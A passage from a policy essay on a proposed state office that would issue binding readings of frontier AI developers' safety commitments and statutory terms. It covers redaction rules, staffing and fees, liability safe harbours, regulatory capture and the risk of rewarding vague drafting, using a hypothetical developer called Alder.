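Under the July bill, a developer that removed information from a published report would have to say what kind it was and why it was removed, keep the original text for at least five years and give the Commerce Department a full copy. An attorney general who thought a developer had removed too much from a verifier's report could ask the department to review the cuts within 30 days. Alder's office could use the same rules. It would publish the whole reading on early access, and perhaps only the outline of the plan for attacking the safeguards.

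Complete secrecy has already caused distrust. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on it in September. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could use unpublished rules to favour a company or political party without anyone finding out.

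If one company obtains a reading of the statute, rivals whose facts match should be able to rely on it too. Otherwise, five companies would ask the same question about paid early access, and the one that asked first would have an advantage. A rival might exaggerate how similar its programme is, so it should have to prove the similarity if the attorney general challenges it, as a nuclear operator must when it uses a method that the NRC approved for someone else.

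Another developer shouldn't be able to rely on a reading of Alder's own clause, because that developer may use the word "sufficient" in a framework with different definitions and thresholds.

### Fees and staff

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so the office could be small. Suppose that each year every lab asks one question about definitions (40 hours of staff time), requests two tests for updates (150 hours each) and submits six plans for testing safeguards (300 hours each). The total for five labs would be 10,700 hours, or six to seven full-time employees, with more than four-fifths of that time spent on the safeguard plans.

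These figures are guesses, but they suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. At $150 an hour, reviewing a test plan would cost $45,000, which any large frontier developer could easily pay. Hiring people who can judge the plans would be harder, since developers want the same people and can pay them far more.

An office funded by fees for its readings might try to please the companies that pay them. The state could instead charge every large developer an annual fee, whether or not the developer asks for a reading, so that the office would earn nothing extra by giving a favorable one.

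### Would a letter give a company cover after a disaster?

If somebody used Alder's model to shut down a hospital, Alder would certainly cite the state's approval of its testing method in its defence. Critics of safe harbours want to prevent this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that complying with a federal regime shouldn't create immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. The Institute for Security and Technology also treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety rules.

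In theory, the office's readings could satisfy both groups. They would stop the attorney general from imposing certain penalties, but the hospital and its patients could still sue. The legislature could also forbid Alder from describing a reading as proof of safety. A jury might still be impressed that state officials had agreed to the test. This is a serious drawback of approving methods for testing safeguards, but it hardly matters for early access, where the dispute is about when Alder must publish a report.

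The July bill would have protected verifiers much more strongly than the office would protect Alder. A victim could have sued a licensed verifier only if the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and would have needed clear and convincing evidence. The bill gave developers no such immunity.

### Would developers ask only easy questions?

Lawyers usually advise against asking a regulator a question when they expect a bad answer. Developers would probably bring the office their strongest cases and withdraw a request if the staff seemed doubtful, as companies already do at the SEC and the IRS. The published readings would then make the office look more lenient than it is.

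The office could publish the questions that developers withdrew, along with the staff's provisional views. This would discourage some requests, because only about five companies could have asked and the office couldn't hide which one did. A better remedy is to let other people ask about the statute too. If the Midas Project could request a reading of "deploy", developers would no longer control which questions about the statute the office answered. They would still control the questions about their own safeguards, because outsiders don't have the facts.

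### Would the staff come to think like the industry?

Staff who deal with the same five companies every month may begin to see problems as those companies do. The experts also come from a small group, and they move easily between writing about the rules, applying them and working for the companies the rules cover. Besides the writer who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another contributor to the November report by Ziosi and colleagues has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone was biased.

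Publishing reasons would help outsiders notice if the office was becoming too friendly with developers. The legislature could also make staff wait before joining a company whose request they had handled, although this would make hiring even harder. The attorney general's signature is probably the better protection, because her lawyers would have less regular contact with developers and would have to defend the reading in public.

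### Why not just rewrite the commitment?

Alder could replace "sufficient" with a list of safeguards tomorrow, and the office should be free to suggest this instead of answering.

But developers don't always make their promises clearer when they revise them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible change from a retreat. A reading should therefore apply only to the version of the clause that the office read, so Alder would lose the reading if it changed the clause. Alder would still need the office to interpret "deploy", which is in the statute.

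### Would readings reward vague drafting?

The most serious objection to interpreting rules that companies write for themselves is that it can reward vague promises. A company that promises three named safeguards has little to ask about, but one that promises "appropriate" safeguards can ask the office to approve whatever it has already done. If the office agrees, the vaguer company ends up with an official letter and more freedom, while its more careful competitor is still held to a strict promise.

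The office could read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. If "sufficient" could reasonably mean either two rounds of outside testing or one, Alder would have to do two. Alder would then have a reason to write more precisely next time. The office could also refuse to interpret a clause if another developer had already worded the same promise more clearly. Such wording often exists. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 51% on their scale, almost three times the median.

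Neither rule would stop a company from promising very little in clear language. To prevent that, the government has to set a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed in August that every large developer's published framework be required to meet federal standards. The July bill would have had the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for frameworks, but it also shows how hard it is to define a minimum precisely. It defined risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Alder would have as much trouble applying that definition as its own word "sufficient".
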